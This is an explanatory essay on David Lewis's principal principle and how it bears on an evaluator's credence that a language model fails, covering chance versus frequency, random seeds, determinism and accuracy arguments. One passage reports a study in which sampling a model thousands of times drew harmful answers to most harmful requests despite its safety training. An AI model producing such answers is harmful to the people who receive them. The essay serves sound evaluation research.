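# Lewis's principal principle and an AI model's chance of failure: when evidence from interpretability should change an evaluator's credence

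## What does the principal principle say?

The principal principle is a rule in the philosophy of probability that connects how strongly a person believes an event will happen with the event's objective probability. The philosopher David Lewis gave the rule its name and standard form in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). Roughly, someone who knows an event's objective probability, and knows nothing that bears on the event more directly, should believe to exactly that degree that it will happen. The rule matters for the safety testing of artificial intelligence because testers now gather both counts of how often a model misbehaves and readings from the computation inside it. The principle gives testers an exact way to ask how much, if anything, they can learn from the readings when they already know how probable misbehaviour is.

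Suppose a developer tells an evaluator that a language model fails on a particular prompt in 1 run out of 1,000. A run is one complete response from the model, and a failure is a run that ends in behaviour that a stated test counts as unsafe. Before the evaluator watches the next run, how strongly should she believe that it will fail? Almost everyone, including Lewis, would say 0.001. This answer depends on the assumptions that "1 run in 1,000" is a probability and not just a tally of past runs, and that she has no better evidence about this particular run. Most of the detail in the principle concerns these two assumptions.

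### Credence, chance and frequency

The evaluator's credence is her degree of belief that the run will fail. It ranges from 0, when she is certain it will not, to 1, when she is certain it will. Two reasonable people can have different credences in the same event because they have seen different evidence.

Chance is the objective probability that an event will happen, whatever anyone believes about it. Lewis's example is a tritium atom, which has a certain chance of decaying within the year. The atom would have that chance even if nobody had ever thought about tritium, and even if no other tritium atoms existed. The second point distinguishes chance from frequency, which is the proportion of actual cases in which the event occurs.

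Chance and frequency are different, though people often treat them as the same thing. A fair coin can land heads nine times in ten, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out, and a coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Lewis argues more generally that if many tosses share the same chance of heads, every possible frequency of heads has some chance of occurring, including frequencies that differ from the chance. This would be impossible if chance and frequency were identical.

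The gap is wide for an evaluator. If each run has a 0.001 chance of failure and the runs are independent, then 1,000 runs will contain no failures with probability 0.37, exactly one with probability 0.37, and two or more with probability 0.26. So a developer who sees one failure in 1,000 runs does not yet know the chance of failure. A model with half or double that chance would also show exactly one failure more than a quarter of the time. The same problem arises in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), where OpenAI models wrote new replies to roughly 100,000 public conversations. One bad reply in a sample of that size is a rate of 0.001%, but Sheahan and Carroll note that the true rate must be about three times as high for the sample to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

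Frequencies are still usually the best evidence available about chances. Without some link between the two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* notes, a person could hold any opinion about a chance, whatever the observed frequencies. Two separate problems are how to set a credence from a tally when the chance is uncertain, and whether a computer program's output has a chance at all. For now, we can assume that it has one and that the evaluator knows it.

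### Lewis's formula

Lewis writes the principle as

C(A | X and E) = x

The letter A stands for a proposition, here "the next run fails". The vertical bar means "given", and the credence in A given B is the credence that A and B are both true, divided by the credence in B.

Here x is a particular number, such as 0.001, and X is the proposition that the chance of A at time t equals that number. Lewis warns against replacing x with the phrase "whatever the chance is". X would then be the trivial truth that the chance equals itself, and the principle would require everyone's credence to match the real chance, even if they had no idea what it was. An evaluator who has never tested the model can rationally have a credence other than 0.001, even if that is the real chance. The principle governs her credence on the supposition that the chance is 0.001, and her actual credence once she is sure of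 that.

The principle specifies a time t because chances change. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. At 11:00 the chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42%. It falls to 26% by 11:30 after some bad turns, then rises to 78% by 11:45 after some good ones. At 11:49 the walker reaches the centre, and the chance is 100% from then on. When people mention a chance without a time, they usually mean the chance at the start of the process, and this is normally what "this model's chance of failing" means too.

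C is what Lewis calls a reasonable initial credence function, meaning the credences that a reasonable person might have before getting any evidence. Pettigrew's *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) recalls Lewis's word for a person in this condition, a "superbaby". This imaginary person lets us separate what someone started with from what she has since learned. A person's credence in A today is her initial credence in A given everything she has learned so far. Lewis allows many different starting points, but none may give zero credence to anything possible, since a person who began that way would go on rejecting some truths whatever the evidence.

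E, finally, is the rest of the person's evidence, provided that it is compatible with X and "admissible", a term the next examples explain. According to the seminar notes *Lewis on chance* (2006), the formula includes E because real people have evidence, and a principle that left it out would not directly fix what they should believe. Meacham (2010), in *Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle*, shows how weak the formula is without E. Suppose that only two possible histories of the world would give a coin a 50% chance of heads, and that someone finds them equally likely. She could be certain of tails on the first history and certain of heads on the second. Her credence in heads, given only that the chance is 50%, would then average 50%, as the shortened formula requires. Yet if she learned that the first history was the actual one, she would be certain of tails while knowing that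 the coin was fair. The full formula rules this out by requiring her credence in heads to be 50% on each history separately.

### Three questions about a coin

Lewis did not try to prove the principle. He put a short questionnaire to his readers and relied on their finding the answers obvious.

In the first question, a coin will be tossed at noon. You are sure that the chance of heads is 50%, and you have no other relevant information. How strongly should you believe that the coin will land heads? The answer is 50%, and the evaluator's credence of 0.001 follows from the same reasoning.

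The second question adds evidence that the coin is biased. Its centre of mass is off, it has landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and duplicates of it have landed heads about 90% of the time over thousands of tosses. You nevertheless remain quite sure that the chance of heads this time is 50%. Lewis's answer is still 50%, because the evidence bears on the outcome only by bearing on the chance, and you have already settled what the chance is. The evaluator's equivalent might be that an earlier version of the model failed in 1 run out of 50, or that colleagues have a bad feeling about this one. These are excellent reasons to doubt the figure of 0.001, but if she has considered them and is still certain of the figure, they give her no further reason to expect a failure.

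One might object that nobody could reasonably stay certain that a coin is fair after 86 heads. Lewis concedes that this may be right but thinks it does not matter. A moral code can forbid robbery and still require those who rob anyway to rob only the rich. Similarly, there is a fact about what a person should believe about the toss if she is unreasonably certain of its chance. The concession matters more for the evaluator than it did for Lewis, because evaluators are rarely certain of a model's chance of failing. While she is uncertain, the earlier version's bad record should change her credence that the model will fail.

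The third question is set in the afternoon, after the toss, when you have heard something about how it went. Perhaps you know that it fell heads, or a fairly reliable witness has said so, or the witness has said that nine of ten tosses fell heads and that the noon toss was one of the ten. You are still just as sure that the chance of heads just before noon was 50%. But your credence in heads should now be far above 50%, and Lewis puts it close to 100%, because this evidence bears on the outcome directly rather than through the chance.

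Lewis calls evidence of the second kind admissible and evidence of the third kind inadmissible. Admissible evidence affects credence about an outcome only through credence about the outcome's chance, so it adds nothing once the chance is settled. He compares this to a murder trial, where the fingerprints on the trigger add nothing to the case once the court has established that the suspect fired the gun.

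Inadmissible evidence need not be conclusive. Say that the evaluator's run is over and a colleague who has skimmed the log reports a failure. The colleague reads 99 logs in 100 correctly, failures and non-failures alike. The evaluator's credence should then be

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

which is ninety times the chance and still a long way from certainty. Failures are so rare that most reports of this kind are mistakes. With a coin, the same colleague's word would have taken her from 50% to 99%. The chance goes on mattering here as the point from which the report moves her, but it is no longer where her credence should end up.

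The principle has to restrict E somehow. As Pettigrew explains, if E logically implies that A is true, the ordinary laws of probability set the credence in A given E at 1, so no rule can also set it at 0.001. It is much harder to say how far the restriction should reach. Lewis remarks that the principle would be empty if no information were admissible and inconsistent if all of it were. He did not define admissibility, but he described some kinds of information that he took to be generally admissible.

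### Why the principle concerns initial credence

Meacham points out that the rule leads to a contradiction if it is stated for the credences a person has now instead of the superbaby's. In this version, given that the chance of A is x, and given any admissible E, your present credence in A should be x. Several philosophers have written it that way, and Meacham notes that Lewis himself did so in a 1994 paper.

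Suppose the evaluator has read the log of yesterday's run and learned that it failed. Her present credence that it failed is 1. She is also certain that the chance of failure just before the run was 0.001, so conditioning on that chance changes nothing, and her present credence in failure given that chance is still 1. The rule for present credences requires it to be 0.001.

The admissibility condition does not solve this problem, because it restricts only the E that someone puts into the formula. If E is something admissible, such as the model's release date, the formula still requires a credence of 0.001. The log is already part of the evaluator's present credences, and the condition does not apply to those. The same problem arises for anyone who has seen how a chance event turned out, so it does not depend on crystal balls or other exotic devices.

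Lewis's original formula avoids this difficulty because it uses an initial credence function, which does not take the log into account. That function gives failure a credence of 0.001 conditional on the chance being 0.001, and a credence of 1 conditional on the chance being 0.001 and the run having failed. These credences are consistent, and the second applies to her. The rule can still be stated for present credences if it covers everything the person knows: if her total evidence is that the chance of A is x, together with admissible evidence, then her credence in A should be x.

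A different repair would keep present credences and apply the rule only at the moment when the chance obtains. Meacham rejects this as too weak. Someone born after a coin toss in 1900 might know that the coin was fair but not how it landed. Surely her credence in heads should be 50%. But the chance of heads today is either 0 or 1, she does not know which, and she was not alive to have a credence when it was 50%, so the repaired rule does not determine her credence. An auditor who arrives a week after a test and has seen none of the logs is in the same situation. Lewis's formula gives her a credence of 0.001 for any one of those runs, regardless of when she forms the belief, as long as nothing she knows bears directly on how the run went.

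### Weights, activations and sampling

The evaluator may also have evidence from inside the model. A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from run to run. Neural networks have millions to trillions of them, according to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026). Text enters the model as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Layer by layer, the weights turn this input into intermediate numbers, called activations, and finally into a score for every token that might come next. Unlike weights, activations differ between inputs and change as the response grows.

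Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how the software converts the scores into a probability distribution and draws one token from it. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely one.

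At ordinary temperatures, then, the same model can refuse a request a thousand times and comply the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around their safety training. When they took only the most likely token at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. They set out to estimate the probability that a model, on one fixed input, produces a response that an automated judge labels harmful. This is the query-level chance of failure, and the most natural reading of the developer's 1 in 1,000.

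Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and activations, while ordinary testers look at its inputs and outputs. Most of the work so far has been on activations, according to *Paper Summary* by Goodfire, the interpretability company where Braun and colleagues did their research. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes a common technique in which researchers record activations while the model processes one prompt and insert them while it processes another, to see what changes. Researchers have used it to find where a model stores particular facts, though they can sometimes alter the same knowledge by intervening elsewhere in the model. Braun and colleagues instead split the weights of a small model, with 67 million parameters, into about 10,000 simple parts and traced which parts lead it to continue "the princess lost" with "her" instead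 of "his".

An evaluator can examine the weights before a run begins, but activations exist only once the model has started processing an input. The activations behind the 200th token of a response depend on the 199 tokens sampled before it. By then, as in Lewis's labyrinth example, the chance that the run ends in failure may no longer be the 0.001 it was at the start.

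## Does an AI model have an objective chance of failing?

All of this assumes that a run has a chance of failing, but the "random" draw of each token is usually not random. The software uses a pseudo-random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed and uses arithmetic to produce a long series of numbers with no apparent pattern. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, Gallow describes a simple generator that multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant, and keeps only the part after the decimal point. Starting again from the same seed produces the same series.

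The weights, the input and the seed therefore determine the whole response before the software produces the first token. Hardware complicates this slightly, because processors round numbers and the rounding can depend on the order in which they add them, so two runs with the same seed occasionally produce different responses. But that order depends on things like how busy the server is, which does not look much like chance either. If a run fails, it seems that it was always going to fail, so it is unclear what the developer can mean by a chance of 1 in 1,000.

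### Three probabilities for one run

The developer may mean the query-level chance, which has an exact definition. At each step, the model's scores give every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of that response, and adding up the probabilities of all responses that count as failures gives the query-level chance. If there is only one such response, and its three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the chance is 0.001. The weights, the input and the temperature fix this number, whatever random number generator the software uses. Real models have too many possible responses to add up, so testers estimate the chance by sampling.

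The deployment-level rate is the probability that the model fails on an input drawn at random from those it will receive in use. It is the average of the query-level chances, weighted by how often each input occurs. It depends on the users as well as the model, so the same model can have different rates in a coding tool and a tutoring app.

Finally, the weights, the input and the seed together determine the seed-level outcome. The run either fails or does not, so its chance of failing is 1 or 0, if "chance" is still the right word.

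A single run can have all three. Suppose that a certain prompt makes up one in ten of a model's inputs in deployment, and that the model's query-level chance of failure is 0.001 on this prompt and zero on all others. Its random number generator accepts 10,000 seeds, ten of which produce a failure on this prompt. A user sends the prompt, and the software happens to pick seed 4,217, which is one of the ten. The correct credence that this run fails depends on what a person knows. It is 0.0001 for someone who knows only that a run took place in deployment, 0.001 for someone who has also seen the prompt, and 1 for someone who has seen the prompt and the seed and has a list of the failing seeds.

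### The case for 0 or 1

Lewis, in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, insisted that only the last of these numbers could be a chance. In a 1986 postscript to his paper on the principal principle, he wrote that a deterministic world, where the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later, contains no chances except 0 and 1. He took the same view of deterministic "enclaves" in an otherwise chancy world. A computer is about as good an enclave as anyone could build, since engineers design chips so that physical noise will not change the results.

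Handfield and Wilson (2014), in *Chance and Context*, trace this view to a single assumption by Lewis, that information about the past is generally admissible. He set no limit on how detailed that information could be. Before a coin toss, it includes every fact about the coin, the tosser and the surroundings, however hard to discover. Before a model's run, it would include the random seed. An ideally rational person who knew all this, and knew how the software works, would be certain of the outcome. If everything she knows is admissible, the chance of failure must equal her credence, which is 0 or 1.

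In *Deterministic Chance?*, Schaffer (2007) gives a fuller argument. He holds that a function counts as chance only if it is connected in the right way to several things, including credence, possibility and the laws of nature. In a deterministic world, he argues, only a function whose values are all 0 or 1 meets this condition. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, sets out this reasoning in detail but rejects the conclusion.

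The argument from credence starts with a run that has a 0.001 chance of failure and is in fact going to fail. Given determinism, the laws and the history of the world up to now guarantee the failure, so a reasonable person's credence in failure given both is 1. But Lewis counts both as admissible, so the principal principle requires that credence to equal the chance. The chance is therefore 1, which contradicts the assumed 0.001. If the run is not going to fail, the same steps give a chance of 0.

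The argument from possibility assumes that if something has a chance of happening, it must be able to happen in the actual circumstances. Suppose a run with seed 4,218 does not fail. That run fails in no possible world with the same laws and the same history, including the same seed, so it had no chance of failing. Schaffer also argues that chances must follow from the laws of nature and the history of the world, and deterministic laws yield only chances of 0 or 1.

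Physical randomness might give some runs an objective chance of failing. Some computers take their seeds from electrical noise, and if that noise is truly indeterministic, even Lewis could allow that a run has a 0.001 chance of failing just before the software reads the seed. A moment later the chance would jump to 0 or 1. The developer's figure would then be an objective chance on some machines, but only because of where the seed came from. If a tester typed in an arbitrary seed by hand, the model would have no such chance, even if her results looked exactly the same.

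Lewis offered believers in determinism a substitute for chance, which he called "counterfeit chance". He divides the possibilities along natural lines, so that people can feasibly find out which division is the actual one but cannot feasibly find out anything that would split it further. The counterfeit chance of an event is the credence a reasonable person would have in it, given the actual division. For a dice player, the relevant facts might include the shape and weighting of the die but not the exact motion of the hand. For an evaluator, they might include the model's weights, the input and the temperature but not the seed.

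Lewis thought this was inferior to real chance. It depends on a standard of what is feasible, so it may have no definite value if nobody has settled that standard. He would not have wanted it in fundamental physics, though he allowed that it would "serve the conversational needs of determinist gamblers".

### Chance relative to a body of evidence

Many philosophers think Lewis was wrong to rule out chances between 0 and 1 under deterministic laws, partly because physics seems to need such probabilities. Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, uses the example of an ice cube in hot water. Classical mechanics allows the ice cube to grow. Physicists explain why we only see ice cubes melt by saying that melting is overwhelmingly probable, and it would be irrational to expect anything else. These probabilities explain what happens and constrain what people should believe,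 as chances do, but on Lewis's theory they cannot be chances. Meacham proposes letting chances depend on facts other than the complete history of the world up to some time.

Handfield and Wilson develop this idea. They call the facts relative to which a chance is defined its evidence base. The chance of A relative to an evidence base E is then

P(A) = C(A | E and T)

where C is a reasonable initial credence function, as in Lewis's formula, and T is the true theory of how chances depend on facts of the kind in E. If E is the history of the world up to the present in full detail, the result is Lewis's chance. If E contains only the cards that are visible in a poker game, the result is the kind of percentage that television broadcasts show beside each player, even though the order of the deck has already settled who will win.

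In the example of the three observers, each number is a chance relative to a different evidence base. One is relative to the mix of inputs, another to the weights and the prompt, and the third to all of these and the seed. These chances are compatible, but anyone who knows the chance relative to a more detailed base should use that one.

According to Handfield and Wilson, the evidence base people are talking about contains the evidence that *could* be known in the context, by the methods the speakers treat as legitimate. Poker players are not allowed to look through the deck, so their evidence base excludes the order of the cards. An honest gambler can therefore be right when he tells a friend that his chance of winning is one half, while the cheat playing against him is also right when he tells someone else that the gambler's chance is zero.

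This account offers a reply to the argument from credence. The full history of the world, including the seed, is not admissible relative to a chance of 0.001, so no contradiction arises. Schaffer also objected that anyone who followed such a chance would accept bets she knew she would lose. But someone who knows that the seed leads to a failure has evidence from outside the base, so the principle does not require her to keep her credence at 0.001.

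The account is harder to apply to software than to cards. A seed is often a number in a log, which an evaluator could look up or choose for herself, and Handfield and Wilson want "available" to cover whatever is available in principle. The seed therefore seems to count as available, which would make the chance 0 or 1 again. The best reply is probably that a testing procedure can limit the available evidence as the rules of poker do, though someone has to specify the procedure. If it requires a fresh seed for every run and forbids selecting seeds by their results, then facts about which seeds fail are off limits, and the chance is 0.001.

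Handfield and Wilson also concede that a given body of facts may not yield definite chances. The query-level chance largely avoids this problem, because the model's own scores supply the probabilities. The problem is more serious for the deployment-level rate, which needs a definite mix of inputs, because developers can only estimate what users will send.

### Chances at different levels

Glynn reaches a similar view starting from the laws of nature. Suppose two pea plants are crossed, each carrying one gene for round peas and one for wrinkled, and one for yellow peas and one for green. Round and yellow are dominant, so Mendel's laws give the offspring a 3/4 chance of round peas, a 1/4 chance of green ones, and a 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.1875 chance of peas that are both. If the underlying physics is deterministic, the physical laws give that same outcome a chance of 0 or 1. Glynn accepts both answers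 as chances at different levels, which don't contradict each other, just as the walker's chances at 11:00 and 11:30 in the labyrinth didn't.

The argument depends on Mendel's laws being real laws, and Glynn thinks they pass the usual tests. We can use them to work out what would have happened in crosses that nobody made, they explain the results of actual crosses, and experiments confirm them, including Mendel's own, in which he crossed 29,000 plants. If the laws are real, the probabilities they yield seem to be real too.

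Glynn also asks what happens if the chance of an outcome depends on fundamental physics. Suppose that physics all but guarantees that a particular cross will produce round green peas, and that only an extremely unlikely quantum event could prevent it. Mendel's laws still give a chance of 0.8125 that the peas will *not* be round and green. Someone who shares Schaffer's view of possibility can accept this figure while the quantum event remains possible, but must replace it with 0 once the event is impossible. It seems bizarre that such a remote possibility should make so large a difference to the chance. The same goes for computers. A stray particle can occasionally flip a bit in memory, so perhaps any run could fail whatever its seed, but surely nobody thinks that the developer's 0.001 depends on this.

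A language model may not have a level of its own in Glynn's sense, because the probability that one model fails on one prompt is not a law of any science. But this probability resembles a law in the ways that matter to the argument, since it applies to runs that nobody has made and repeated sampling can confirm it. Still, Handfield and Wilson's version fits more easily because it needs only a list of the facts that count as given.

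### Roulette wheels and seeds

To explain why fixed outcomes should produce a stable probability, Gallow's account starts from the method of arbitrary functions, a mathematical technique that Henri Poincaré applied to games of chance.

Suppose a roulette wheel has 36 equal pockets, alternately black and red, each spanning 10 degrees. The croupier starts it at speed V, and friction slows it at a constant rate d, so it turns through V²/(2d) degrees before stopping. If the pointer begins at the edge of a black pocket, black wins when the wheel turns between 0 and 10 degrees, red wins between 10 and 20, and the winning color keeps alternating every 10 degrees. If d is 50 degrees per second per second, a starting speed of 600 degrees per second produces exactly ten full turns, and black wins. At 601 degrees per second red wins, and at 602 black wins again.

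The speeds that give black and red alternate so finely that almost any probability distribution over speeds gives each colour a probability of about one half, whether the croupier tends to spin hard or gently. The exception is a distribution with spikes at speeds that give the same colour, such as 600 and 602, and little probability at 601. So the method yields a probability of one half only if something rules out such spikes.

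Gallow rules out spiky distributions over the wheel's speeds by using the credences of a reasonable person who has no evidence, the "superbaby" of Lewis's principle. She has no reason to think a speed of 600 much more likely than 601. The chance of black is the credence she would give to the black-winning speeds once she had learned how the wheel works. Gallow's slogan is that chance is "reasonable initial credence, conditioned on, and filtered through, dynamics". The credence has to be initial because a tip that the wheel will stop on black might make a spiky distribution reasonable without changing the chance.

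On this account, chance depends partly on ignorance and partly on how the world works. If the black pockets had more friction than the red ones, the chance of black would be above one half even if nobody had noticed. Gallow shows that, given some modest assumptions about rationality, these chances obey a version of the principal principle. A precise measurement of the starting speed is inadmissible because it is evidence about the colour but doesn't change the chance.

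In a language model, the seed plays the role of the wheel's starting speed. The ten failing seeds are scattered among the 10,000, and someone with no evidence about the seed has no reason to favour 4,217 over 4,218. If she spreads her credence fairly evenly, about 0.001 of it will fall on failing seeds. Failing seeds are much rarer than black-winning speeds, though, and a stretch of several hundred seeds may contain none, so her credence has to be even over much longer stretches than it does for the wheel. Real generators commonly accept billions of seeds, so even these longer stretches can be a small part of the range.

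If a testing program resets its random number generator to the same seed before every run, then, apart from hardware effects, 1,000 runs of one prompt would all be copies of a single run. Either none of them would fail or all of them would, and neither result would be much evidence about the query-level chance.

Gallow's own example with a generator is a slot machine that pays out whenever the generator produces a number between 0.222 and 0.223. The chance of a payout on the 300th pull is then about 1 in 1,000. But suppose the owners chose the seed by rolling a die to pick one of six candidates, exactly one of which leads to a payout on that pull. The payout then also has a chance of 1 in 6. Gallow accepts both chances, but says that someone who knows the whole story should have a credence of 1/6. Among 6,000 machines with this history, she should expect about 1,000 payouts, not 6. Her knowledge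 of the six candidates is evidence about the seed, so it is inadmissible relative to the smaller chance. If she did not know that exactly one candidate would win, her credence should stay at 1/1,000. An evaluator would be like the person who knows the whole story if she learned that a colleague had rolled a die to choose between six seeds, one of which was known to fail.

### The coin-tossing machine

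Gallow takes seriously the feeling that none of this is really chance, and illustrates it with a machine that Persi Diaconis and colleagues built to toss coins. The machine controls each toss so precisely that a coin placed in it heads up will land heads up, which is very hard to regard as chance. Yet a toss by hand might begin in exactly the same way, and the only important difference seems to be that nobody knows how it began.

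A model with a fixed seed looks like this machine, since it gives the same response to the same prompt every time. But anyone can see which way up the coin went in and so know how it will land, whereas nobody can predict the response from the seed 4,217 without running the model with that seed on that prompt or doing an equivalent calculation. Until someone does, an evaluator who has read the seed is in practice no better placed than one who has not, and 0.001 is still a sensible credence. Afterwards she knows the outcome, but Lewis's theory treats the two situations alike because his ideally rational person would have worked out the answer at once.

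### What the evaluator can keep

Philosophers still dispute whether determinism is compatible with chances between 0 and 1. McCoy (2019), in *No Chances in a Deterministic World*, argues that it is not, and that statistical mechanics gives no reason to think otherwise. Briggs, in *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance*, defends a broadly Lewisian theory on which a deterministic world can have chances that guide credence, though these chances no longer attach to particular times. Lyon (2011), in *Deterministic probability*, takes a middle position, holding that the probabilities of statistical mechanics are objective but are a different kind of thing from chances.

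As Gallow points out, some of the disagreement about whether a run can have a chance between 0 and 1 may be only about the word "chance". A sceptic who insists that the run's real chance is 0 or 1 can still agree that the weights and the input fix a probability of 0.001, that fresh seeds would very likely produce failures at about this rate over many runs, and that someone with no evidence about the seed should have a credence of 0.001 in failure. An evaluator can use this probability before she knows the outcome, but she can't use the sceptic's chance until afterwards, because it would require her to be certain of failure if the run is going to fail and certain of success if it is not.

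She could no longer apply Lewis's principle exactly as he meant it. She would need a version for the replacement probability, such as those of Handfield and Wilson, Glynn, and Gallow, and she would have to say which facts she was treating as given. Specifying those facts matters even if the sceptics are wrong. In the example, the text of the prompt is inadmissible relative to the deployment-level rate of 0.0001, so seeing it should raise her credence tenfold. Relative to the query-level chance of 0.001, the text is already part of the evidence base, so it should not change her credence.

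## Why should credence equal a known chance?

Suppose an evaluator is certain that a model has a 0.01 chance of failing on some prompt, yet her credence that the next run will fail is 0.05. Lewis expected his readers to see at once that this is a mistake. But the axioms of probability do not require credences to match chances, as Barrett and Chen (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, so someone who rejects the principal principle can still be consistent.

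Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis' Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, finds it puzzling that chances should guide belief, just as other philosophers have found it puzzling that moral facts should guide action. Both seem to be facts about the world that also determine what people should do or think. Lewis saw the problem too, and wrote in a 1994 passage that Loewer quotes that nobody should call a feature of reality "chance" without first showing that knowledge of it "could constrain rational credence". Philosophers have tried to show this in two well-known ways, by arguing that people who follow the principle predict frequencies better than people who don't, or that they have more accurate credences.

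### Guessing over many runs

*The Third Way on Objective Probability* (Hoefer, 2007) starts from a definition of chances as facts about the overall pattern of events in the world's history. On this definition, if a kind of event has very many opportunities to happen and its chance is 0.01, it must happen about 1% of the time, at a fairly stable rate and in no obvious order. If history had gone differently enough, the chance would have been different too. This definition causes trouble for the principle in some unusual cases.

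Suppose each run has a 0.01 chance of failing, and people repeatedly guess what proportion of the next batch will fail. Someone who always guesses 0.01 will usually be closer than someone who always guesses 0.05. In batches of 100 independent runs, 0.05 is closer only when at least four runs fail, which happens in about 2% of batches. Guessing the exact proportion for each batch would be better still, but Hoefer notes that this would require seeing the future.

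The evaluator may care about only one run, but Hoefer argues that having a credence of 0.01 throughout a batch is the same as having that credence in each of its runs, and that these credences could not be reasonable as a series if each were unreasonable.

This step needs more support when failures are rare. If the chance of failure is 1%, a credence of 0 is closer to the outcome than a credence of 0.01 on about 99 runs in 100. About 60% of batches of 50 runs contain no failures, so 0 is usually the closest guess for a batch too. The comparison must therefore consider the size of the errors as well as how often one guess beats another. Suppose that exactly one of 100 runs fails, and score each run by the squared difference between the credence and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise). The total error is 1.00 for a constant credence of 0, 1.15 for 0.05, and 0.99 for 0.01, which is the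 lowest total any constant credence can achieve.

Hoefer's argument is also weaker when the event has had few opportunities to happen. Hoefer imagines a roulette wheel with 43 slots, whose symmetry gives double zero a chance of 1/43. If the wheel spins only 800 times in all of history, double zero might come up 32 times, or once in 25 spins. Hoefer still takes the chance to be 1/43, but concedes that neither 1/43 nor 1/25 is sure to be the better credence for betting in most short series of spins. Many prompts raise the same problem, because a user may send one only once. The query-level chance for such a prompt comes from the model's scores, not from a record of past runs. To cover it, Hoefer would need a broader pattern, such as how closely outcomes match the calculated probabilities wherever software samples tokens in this way.

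### Expected accuracy

Pettigrew's argument does not need a long series of runs. The first version, in *Accuracy, Chance, and the Principal Principle* (Pettigrew 2012), measures how far a person's credences are from the chances. For any credences that violate the probability axioms or a version of the principal principle, there are others that obey both and are closer to every possible set of chances. According to *Chance, Credence and Circles* (Cariani 2017), Pettigrew came to prefer a second version, which measures distance from the truth instead. If we ultimately want to be right about what happens, it is unclear why we should aim at chances, which leave out some of the truth.

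For a single run, the measure is the squared error used above. If the evaluator's credence in failure is 0.05, her error is 0.95² = 0.9025 if the run fails and 0.05² = 0.0025 if it does not. Weighting these by a chance of 0.01 gives her expected error:

0.01 × 0.9025 + 0.99 × 0.0025 = 0.0115

With a credence of 0.01 it would be

0.01 × 0.9801 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0099

More generally, if the chance is p and the credence is c, the expected error is

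p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p − 2pc + c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on her credence. The other term, (c − p)², is the penalty for departing from the chance, and it is zero only when c equals p. Here the penalty is 0.04² = 0.0016, which is the difference between the two results.

Pettigrew combines this measure with a rule about rationality. Leaving aside some technical conditions, a credence is irrational if an alternative has a lower expected error under every chance that might be the real one. If the evaluator knows that the chance is 0.01, any credence other than 0.01 is irrational, because 0.01 has the lowest expected error. If she knows only that the chance is either 0.01 or 0.05, a credence of 0.10 is irrational, because a credence of 0.05 has a lower expected error in both cases: 0.0115 against 0.0180 if the chance is 0.01, and 0.0475 against 0.0500 if it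 is 0.05. Pettigrew (2018), in *Précis and Replies to Briggs, Joyce, and Kotzen*, gives the example of someone who learns that a candidate has between a 70% and a 90% chance of winning an election, and so should not be 98% confident that the candidate will win.

The argument depends on how we measure error. If we used the plain difference instead of its square, the expected error would be p + c(1 − 2p). For any chance below one half, this is smallest when c is 0, so the evaluator should be certain that the run will not fail. *Rationalizing the Principal Principle for Non-Humean Chance* (Khawaja 2022) shows that the argument works with any "strictly proper" measure, of which squared error is one. On such a measure, a person with consistent credences always expects them to be more accurate than any others. The plain difference is not strictly proper, because someone with a credence of 0.01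 would expect to do better by switching to 0, even though she had learned nothing new. This seems a good reason to reject the measure, and it does not depend on the principal principle.

### Do the arguments go in a circle?

A more serious worry is that the calculation weights the errors by the chance. The evaluator whose credence is 0.05 might weight them by her own credence instead. Her expected error would then be 0.0475 if she kept her credence at 0.05 and 0.0491 if she moved it to 0.01, so she would see no reason to move it. To persuade her, we would have to explain why we should use the chance to judge which credence is better, and that seems very close to the principle we were trying to justify.

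Strevens (1999), in *Objective Probability as a Guide to the World*, raised this kind of problem before Hoefer and Pettigrew published their arguments. As Hoefer reports, Strevens thinks that no theory of chance can justify the principle. Strevens proved that following the principle is a winning strategy in a fairly short series of bets if the frequency turns out close enough to the chance. But he held that nothing guarantees this, and on most theories of chance we can say only that the frequency has a high chance of being close. To move from that high chance to confidence that the frequency will be close, we would have to rely on the principle itself. My figure of 2% for the unusual batches has the same problem if it is only a chance.

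Hoefer avoids the circle by including the match between chances and frequencies in the definition of chance. Strevens had considered such a definition and objected that it would make the existence of chances much harder to establish. Hoefer answers that this is a problem for theories about infinite series, not for one based on patterns in actual events. The answer seems right, but it helps only those who accept Hoefer's theory. Someone who takes the query-level chance to be whatever the model's scores imply still needs a reason to expect the frequencies to match it.

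Pettigrew's defence is that the rule about rationality is more general than the principal principle, and that any attempt to derive the rule from the principle needs stronger assumptions than the rule itself. Cariani replies that an argument begs the question if a doubter would have no reason to accept one of its premises, even if the conclusion is not hidden among them. People normally use their own credences to choose between options, and the doubter will ask why chances should overrule those credences here. Pettigrew admits that the argument will not satisfy anyone who does not already think we should defer to chances in some way. It is still useful to someone who does, because it turns a vague respect for chances into an exact rule.

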